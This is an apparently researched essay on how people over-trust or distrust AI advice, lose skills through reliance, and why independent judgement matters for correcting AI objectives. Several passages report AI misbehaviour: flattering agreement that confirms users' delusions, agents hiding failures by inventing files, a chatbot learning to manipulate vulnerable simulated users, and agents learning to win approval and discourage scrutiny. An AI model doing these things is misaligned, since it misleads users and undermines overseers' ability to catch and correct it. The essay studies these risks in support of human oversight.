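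In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants who had a chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong. Participants without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Participants with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

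The 80 per cent figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of unaided, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy, from 46 to 31.5 per cent, is a better measure of the damage. If the drop came entirely from people who opened the chatbot, as seems likely, their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points.

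A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but did not change how often they followed wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice more often than the control group, 42 per cent of the time compared with 20 per cent. They were also slightly more willing to follow correct advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong advice, and they solved 45.5 per cent of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64 per cent of those they did alone. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

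People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were generally less likely to. Participants had reason to trust the chatbot, because an ordinary one would have solved most of these puzzles and nobody had told them that this one was rigged. Deferring to a system that is usually right is sensible, but the experiments show that people who do so often miss its errors, even when a little arithmetic would reveal them.

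An AI system's answer can also stop people from recognising that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first of the five experiments, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. In the second, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

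In a later experiment, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76. When participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but still did worse than people without AI. When reminded of the stakes before every question, participants with access declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those without. The effect was about as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

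Film trivia with a few cents at stake is weak evidence of how often AI misleads people in matters they care about, and several stronger models answered most of the questions correctly. But not knowing is an important reason to check something, and a ready answer seems to remove the feeling of not knowing, whether or not the answer is true.

Experts can also miss the gap. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

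### Conversations with Claude

In laboratory studies, researchers can plant errors and count how many people accept them, but they have no list of the errors in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for conversations of a kind likely to lead people astray. The team, from Anthropic and two outside research groups, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model filtered out those with negligible risk, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated three kinds of risk in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

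*Reality distortion* means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In *value judgement distortion*, the user hands moral judgements to Claude, and in *action distortion*, decisions or actions that depend on the user's own values. A mild case might be a mistaken statistic that Claude leaves uncorrected, or a user who asks whether to send a message now. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

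| Kind of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

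About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Reality distortion most often came from flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and rarely from invention. Users mostly asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and seldom objected to them.

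These ratings describe only the potential for harm. The team also found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

The team also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". But it stayed above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief. Unlike someone who regrets sending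 a message, a person who now believes in a conspiracy has not noticed that anything went wrong, and may be grateful to the chatbot for what it told them.

The comparison is loose because people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question. The ratings would still be a poor guide for training, since people gave high ratings to some of the conversations that worry the researchers most. However, when the team used Anthropic's own reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, the share of disempowering answers did not change substantially.

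The rates depend on how well one language model classifies conversations. The team compared its ratings with those of a single human labeller on 50 conversations, 350 ratings in all. The two agreed exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. A difference of one level matters because moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe. The test set also contained an unusually large share of severe cases, so it is a poor guide to how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary conversations. If it wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the severe cases it found. The study probably also missed real cases, since the first filter discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate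 or severe.

The study also used Claude models to rate conversations with Claude models, so it would miss any problem that these models all fail to detect, which could include some kinds of flattery. The study is therefore better evidence that these patterns exist, and that users often like them, than of how common they are.

### Distrust of correct advice

People also make the opposite mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations because they have seen the system fail or overestimate their own ability. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) adds that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid. In a randomised trial that *AI Consilium* reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. This may be because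 the doctors overruled GPT-4 when it was right.

The same people can both reject a system's good advice and accept its bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. But when they were wrong and the model was right, they rejected its advice 36 per cent of the time, and when they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 35 per cent of the time.

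When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians accepted 77 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them, compared with 34 per cent without one. But citations also lowered their resistance to wrong advice from 92 to 35 per cent. Citations made the physicians more trusting without making them better at telling good advice from bad. This is a problem for the idea of curing overreliance by teaching people to be sceptical, because the physicians were already very sceptical of advice without citations and lost most of its benefit as a result.

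Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) changed their minds less often. They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The study's automation bias rate of about 7 per cent is the share of all assessments that ended in a wrong switch. It is not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80 per cent, which covers only cases where people asked for advice and it was wrong. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

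Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence that people learn from errors they can see. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers assigned. For the first four questions, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. Students were shown the correct answer after each conversation. Among students whose model was always wrong, the share who gave in when it disagreed with them fell from 56 per cent on the first question to 35 per cent on the fourth.

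Of the students whose model had earlier been wrong, 61 per cent still accepted its answer to the fifth question, which they had been especially unsure about, compared with 95 per cent of those whose model had always been right. The model was no less persuasive when it argued for a false answer than for a true one, so the students apparently judged it by its record rather than its arguments.

A model's track record helped people decide whether to accept its advice only when they learned the correct answers. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received this feedback accepted the advice of a consistently right model 67 per cent of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. People without feedback accepted the right model's advice 38 per cent of the time and the wrong model's 48 per cent, which was not a reliable difference.

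The studies suggest that people resist advice mainly when they already have a firm view or have seen the system fail. Students who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade, and the pathologists had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. People defer most when they have no view, as with the film questions, and when they don't find out afterwards whether the advice was good. Explanations can also increase overreliance, according to earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone.

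Even people who recognise that a system is unreliable may not learn why. After the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked the students how likely it was that the model had made honest mistakes, and that it had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. Students with the consistently wrong model rated the two almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although only the second was true. The distinction matters because a more knowledgeable model would make fewer honest mistakes, but would not be more helpful if it still pursued the wrong objective.

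## What long reliance does to the ability to judge

People who accept wrong advice in a short experiment still have the knowledge they brought to it. Someone who relies on a system for years may lose some of that knowledge, and someone who has used it from the start may never acquire it. People would then notice fewer of the system's errors even if the system had not improved. Researchers worried about this long before chatbots existed, when companies began to automate factories and aircraft.

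### The operator's remaining tasks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when engineers automate as much of an industrial process as they can. They often regard the human operator as unreliable, yet leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the plant like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace.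 A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct.

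A deeper problem is that the operator must check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than the operator does. The operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, perhaps without the knowledge to do so. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". People face a similar difficulty when they check an AI system's answer to a question they could not have answered alone.

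The damage to people's judgment may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. More reliable systems make this worse because people get fewer chances to practise. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

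Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators and pilots, but the paper explains a mechanism and does not measure how much skill people lose. Some of the argument applies only to people who must act within seconds or minutes, unlike someone reviewing a contract, who can take an afternoon and look things up. The points about missing practice and later generations also apply to office work, and researchers have begun to test them with AI.

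### Doing, learning and judging

These researchers have measured different abilities, but commentators often treat the results as interchangeable. One is doing a task without help, such as translating a letter into French. Another is learning to do the task. A third is judging somebody else's work, such as noticing that a translation has reversed the meaning of a sentence.

People can judge some tasks well without being able to do them well. A restaurant critic may be a poor cook, and a mathematician can often check a proof they would never have found. For other tasks, judging requires nearly the same skill as doing. A doctor has to search a medical image to find out whether an AI system has missed a growth in it, for example. Evidence that people have become worse at a task is therefore evidence that they have become worse at judging it only to the extent that judging and doing require the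 same skill.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for experts who stop practising and get worse, and "never-skilling" for novices who never become skilled. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after they start using AI. Novices have no earlier skill to measure against, so to detect never-skilling, researchers must compare them with a group that learned without AI.

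### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics used the system on some days and not on others, so the doctors continued to do many examinations without it.

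The team compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. These figures measure how well doctors search unaided, but they also bear on doctors' ability to judge the system, since they need the same skill to notice what it has missed.

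Lost skill may not explain the whole fall. Poland's national colonoscopy screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. The later examinations may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways the records don't show.

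The results with AI switched on add to this doubt. In earlier randomised trials, such systems raised detection by about eight percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either they were searching so much less carefully that the system could not make up for it, or something else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and they suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided group have already come to depend on it.

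About two thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be random variation. A small group that does unusually well for three months will often do worse in the next three by chance. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas as before, roughly six per hundred examinations, though the numbers were too small to rule out a moderate decline.

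*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from Norway, although Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3 to 26.7 per cent with AI and was 27.2 per cent after its removal. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

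The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The data for the experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors did their last phase well over a year after their first, so improvement over time may have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish team tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian team tested doctors after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. Doctors who are used to seeing a box around every suspicious spot may look less carefully on a day without boxes, then recover the habit once the boxes are gone for good. If so, the Polish doctors had lost attentiveness more than skill. Their patients would still have suffered, but restoring attention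 is presumably quicker than retraining.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. However, the team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

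Skills may suffer more when they go unused for many years. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Generative AI tools are still too new for any study to cover such a long period.

### Worse results after fifteen minutes

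People can do worse on their own after using AI, even when they have had no time to forget anything. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot that already had the solutions. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

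In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, where weak participants could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, used a test taken before anyone had access to the chatbot. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

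How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked without AI. All the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may simply have been more willing to make an effort.

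People do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Those who copied answers had missed some practice, and they may also have resented going back to working things out. They were paid whether or not their answers were correct, so it was easy to skip problems. Liu and colleagues measured performance on the problems, and their results call for caution in interpreting other studies, because a fall in unaided performance soon after AI use can reflect lower effort as well as lost ability.

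### Learning with a chatbot

The largest trial on learning took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 mathematics students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The students came from about fifty classes in three grades and had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a tutor that used the same model with instructions designed to protect learning.

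During practice, the free chatbot raised students' scores by 48 per cent and the guided tutor raised them by 127 per cent. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the free chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, which had practised without AI. Students who had used the guided tutor largely avoided this harm, but they did not do significantly better than the textbook group.

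In this trial, practice scores were a very poor proxy for learning. A school that judged by them would have preferred either chatbot to a textbook, although neither chatbot improved exam results and one made them worse. Students also had trouble judging their own learning, because a page of correct answers gave little sign of whether they could produce another without the chatbot.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison. However, the trial measured only learning, on a few topics over a short period. It did not test whether students could recognise a wrong solution written by someone else, although Bastani and colleagues say learning matters partly because people need to check AI's output.

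Other people have learned from AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT showed learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for those without help. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. An AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations, and agents with access to it resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. They kept some of this gain when the assistant went down. Newer agents also seemed to adopt the habits of the best ones.

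The result counts against the idea that help always weakens the person who gets it, although the outages were not a planned test and all the agents worked for one firm. Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and apply the lesson to the next case, whereas a student who copies a solution skips that practice. People who asked for hints about fractions also did better, which fits this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by randomly assigning people to different ways of using the same tool at work.

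### The closest evidence on judging

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came closer to measuring the ability to judge. In work connected with Anthropic, they asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

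The quiz covered finding errors in code, understanding what code does and explaining the ideas behind the library. The researchers chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code, and they left out questions that required writing code. Lenharo reports that the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent, and that AI users did especially poorly on questions about diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them. The assistant did not save significant time on average, partly because some people spent so long writing questions to it.

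The researchers watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns in how people used the assistant. People who delegated all the coding finished fastest but averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. People who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. Only 26 people had the assistant, or about four for each pattern, and they chose their own approach, so those who learned more may have been better programmers to begin with.

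The experiment shows that people can produce working code without acquiring the knowledge they would need to check it. This result is about learning among people who had known the library for half an hour. It does not show that an experienced programmer loses the ability to find errors, and no one taking the quiz had to decide whether to accept an AI system's work.

Surveys cover more people and longer use but measure less. In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. According to Shen and Tamkin's summary, the workers reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI. A labour-saving tool should reduce effort, and the workers' answers don't show whether they had avoided drudgery or stopped thinking. On Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, people with a chatbot were more confident than people without one.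 Lee and colleagues' survey recorded people's impressions of their own thinking, which are a weak substitute for a test, so it measured none of the three abilities directly. Because it was taken only once, it also cannot show a decline.

Other surveys have linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more in the first place. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, review this research and conclude that it has not shown a lasting decline after people stop using AI. They treat irreversible decline as a hypothesis and build a mathematical model to explore when it could occur.

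Tsipursky also describes an experiment that did test judgement, with 758 knowledge workers. On a management problem that researchers chose because AI handled it badly, people with AI were 19 per cent less likely to find the right answer than people without it. This is automation bias, and it happened within one session. The participants may have kept all their professional knowledge but not used it.

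None of the studies described here directly tested what long reliance on AI does to judgement. A direct test would assign some people to use AI for months and others to work without it, then give both groups the same outputs with planted errors and count how many each group caught. This would be even harder where experts disagree about what counts as an error. *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (University of Bath, 2026) argues that managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure may gradually lose their practical and moral judgement, while those who must justify their decisions may sharpen it. The account is plausible, but it is a theory and includes no measurements.

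### A possible feedback loop

The discussion so far has treated the system as fixed while people's abilities change. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), researchers from the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society argue that the system and people's abilities could each make the other worse. The paper is about AI agents that ask a person to approve some of the steps in a long task.

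An alert overseer reads an agent's plan and sometimes refuses it. After dozens of requests, the same person may approve anything that reads well. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, the agent learns to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give the overseer less reason to look closely, so later approvals are even weaker evidence that the work was good. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want well-checked work.

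Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its links varies:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers tire and look less closely | Developers' own accounts, studies of people supervising coding agents | Observed, partly through self-report |
| Long use weakens their skill | Studies of doctors and accountants | Mixed |
| People take fluent text or citations as signs of accuracy | Studies of chatbot users | Observed |
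| Developers train on users' approval | OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o | Observed for chatbot ratings, conjecture for approvals of agents' actions |
| Models learn to win approval without doing better work | Experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues | Observed, with faulty training data in one case and simulated users in the other |
| Agents learn to discourage scrutiny, which weakens oversight further | None | Conjecture |

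Nobody has observed the whole loop in operation, and some of its links are weaker than they look. A tired overseer who approves more bad plans gives the agent less reason to plan well, just as raters who approve wrong answers weaken a model's incentive to be correct. But an overseer who approves everything doesn't teach the agent to deceive, because every plan earns the same reward. The loop requires overseers who still reject some plans, but reject them because of how they read.

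The loop also requires failures to stay hidden. If an approved change breaks a program the next day, the overseer has a reason to look harder, and a developer can record the failure and train against it. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments became harder to persuade once they learned that a model had been wrong. Automatic checks, which account for a growing share of training, don't depend on anyone's attention, although they have gaps. The loop is most plausible for work whose faults appear late or never, such as advice or research summaries.

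An agent might also learn which parts of its work people seldom inspect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting sources. They suggest that an agent able to predict what an overseer will overlook could confine its faults to those places. This suggestion is conjecture for agents doing real work, but Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out the 2 per cent of simulated users whose approval it could win by harmful means.

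### Whether people will adapt

One objection is that these effects are modest and temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. If so, designing systems around today's difficulties could be a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that the comparison fails because people using a search engine assess the documents it returns, whereas people overseeing an agent are asked to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also point to the growing number of users who report difficulty paying attention, and to brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model. Finally, they argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and that better reasoning can increase some faults that overseers must catch, such as calls to tools that don't exist.

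The difference in tasks is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, though it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The brain recordings add little evidence. According to Jolakoski and colleagues, they come from 54 adults who wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, and lower connectivity between brain regions during a task does not establish lasting damage. The speed of change could make adaptation harder or easier, because new models bring unfamiliar faults but may also make fewer errors.

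The learning studies give the objection some support, since people who asked for hints or explanations seemed to lose little or nothing. But 61 per cent of the people with a chatbot in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants had no reason to care about fractions, and a programmer whose job depends on understanding the code might behave differently. Deadlines, however, give programmers a reason to delegate everything, which was the fastest approach in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

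People may also adapt by giving up a skill they no longer need, as many drivers with satellite navigation have done with map reading. That is harmless as long as the system works and serves the driver's purpose. To respond in any other way, people would have to find out that their skills had declined. The Polish clinics recorded detection rates and the Turkish school set an exam, but few employers test how well their staff work without AI, or how many of the AI's errors they catch.

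## The argument that the capacity to judge is a safeguard

Losing a skill does little harm if a machine reliably does the same work well. The worry is that the machine may be optimising something slightly different from what people want, and that people may need the lost skill to find this out. The capacity to judge is the ability to tell whether an output serves one's purpose, by a standard that does not come from the system itself. The argument for deliberately keeping it has four premises:

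1. Every AI system's objective differs somewhat from what people want.
2. To correct an objective, somebody has to notice that it has failed.
3. To notice, they need a standard that does not come from the system.
4. Relying on a system without precautions weakens people's command of that standard.

If all four are true, people should maintain the capacity to judge a system even while it works well, because otherwise they may be unable to tell when it no longer does.

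The first premise has the most support. The second has exceptions, since developers sometimes improve an objective without noticing a specific failure, for instance by collecting more ratings. But more ratings help only if the raters can see what is wrong. An automatic check, such as a set of software tests, can provide the independent standard, though someone still has to judge whether the tests cover what matters. The claim that reliance weakens judgement is the least certain, since studies of experienced doctors conflict and nobody has tested judgement itself over years of use.

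The argument also depends on people being able to act on what they notice. A passenger who sees that a driverless car has taken a wrong turn is no better off for noticing if they have no way to stop the car.

### An early version

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped to develop RLHF, gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observed that trial and error works very well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many messages and keep whichever one persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but this method can't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether he got that right.

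Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expected proxies to stop tracking what they stand for. A police force that optimises for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security might start by policing better and end by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. For a while, people would notice such problems, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. As the systems became more complex, this work would become too hard for human reasoning. People would then use trial and error for that too, guided by another easily measured goal. They might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time.

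The essay describes a scenario and offers no data, but the scenario's first stage fits what has happened since. Optum's developers changed what their health-care tool predicted after outsiders compared its scores with patients' illnesses, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained. In both cases, people noticed the failure by judging the system against a standard other than its own score.

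In Christiano's story, correcting AI systems becomes too hard for people, whereas Bainbridge and later researchers describe people losing skills they once had. Preserving today's skills addresses only that loss. If correction also gets harder, people will need better judgement than they have now, or tools that extend it.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave a reason to act early, comparing heavy reliance on AI to having 100 billion employees who do all the work. People who then wanted to end that reliance would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI would be powerful enough to stop them. If he is right, judgement protects people only while they are still able to act on it.

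### What correction can guarantee

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a model to show how optimising an incomplete score can ruin whatever the score omits. They also studied a version in which a person can intervene. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either switches the robot off, leaves its score unchanged or gives it a new one. The new score can still cover only a limited number of attributes, so the person has to decide which to include.

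The choice depends on a quantity called sensitivity:

sensitivity = (utility gained from slightly more of an attribute) ÷ (resources that the increase uses up)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much it is currently worth per unit of resources. Theorem 3 concerns a score that covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as the person does. Close enough to the current state, any efficient change that raises this score also raises true utility, because an efficient robot that takes resources from an omitted attribute spends them all on attributes in the score, where each unit is worth more. Further away, the sensitivities may have changed so much that the trade is no longer a good one.

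Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure. If the person updates the score before the robot has moved too far, every stage brings an improvement, and these improvements accumulate. The guarantee ends when the sensitivities are equal, because the person can then no longer pick out a set of attributes that matter more than the rest.

The guarantee has demanding conditions. The person must see the whole state of the world, including what the score omits, and know which attributes matter most now. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how often the person looks, so if it works twice as fast, the person has to look twice as often.

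The robot must also be efficient, meaning it never changes the world more than its score requires. An inefficient robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the only safe policy would then be to switch it off immediately. Finally, the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change its score.

The theorem does not require the person to be able to do the robot's work. Someone who could never build a recommendation system can still notice that a community has become miserable. But the theorem assumes that the person can judge, and shows the value of that ability. It gives no reason to believe that real people meet the conditions.

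### How good the judge has to be

The recommendation feed example from the same paper shows the value of imperfect judgement. As before, revenue (A) and engagement (B) start at 1, and diversity (C) and well-being (D) start at 7, which gives a utility of 16. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100.

In this example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right score at that point. As the feed changes, the sensitivities converge until all four reach 0.1 at (5, 5, 5, 5). A person who sees everything accurately will stop there, where utility is at its maximum of 20.

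Now suppose the judge overestimates diversity and well-being by e each. The judge then lets the optimiser run until revenue and engagement each exceed the other two by e. True utility at that point is 2 × √(100 − e²), as long as diversity and well-being are still above their floor of zero.

| Judge's overestimate of C and D | Stopping point (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
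| 1 | (5.47, 5.47, 4.47, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| 3 | (6.27, 6.27, 3.27, 3.27) | 19.08 |
| 6 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 16 |
| Judge sees only the score | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 |

A judge who is wrong by 3 believes that diversity is nearly twice its true level at the stopping point, yet still secures 77 per cent of the possible gain. The loss grows roughly with the square of the mistake, and a mistake of 6 removes the whole gain. A small decline in judgement loses almost none of the gain, so people may not notice it.

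Underestimating diversity and well-being by 3 loses just as much, because the judge stops the optimiser too early, at (3.27, 3.27, 6.27, 6.27). A judge who underestimates them by 6 never lets the optimiser start, which forgoes the whole gain but leaves nobody worse off than before.

Rough judgement helps far more when the possible losses are large. In the variant where each further cut to diversity and well-being frees fewer resources, full optimisation with a floor of −100 took utility from 0 to −198.6. A judge who overestimates both attributes by 3 would stop the optimiser at about −3.4.

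Even a perfect judge can look too late. If revenue and engagement each rise by 6 between two inspections, the judge first sees the state (7, 7, 1, 1), after the gain has disappeared. In the model, the judge can then reverse the damage by rewarding diversity and well-being, but a real community may not recover once its members have left.

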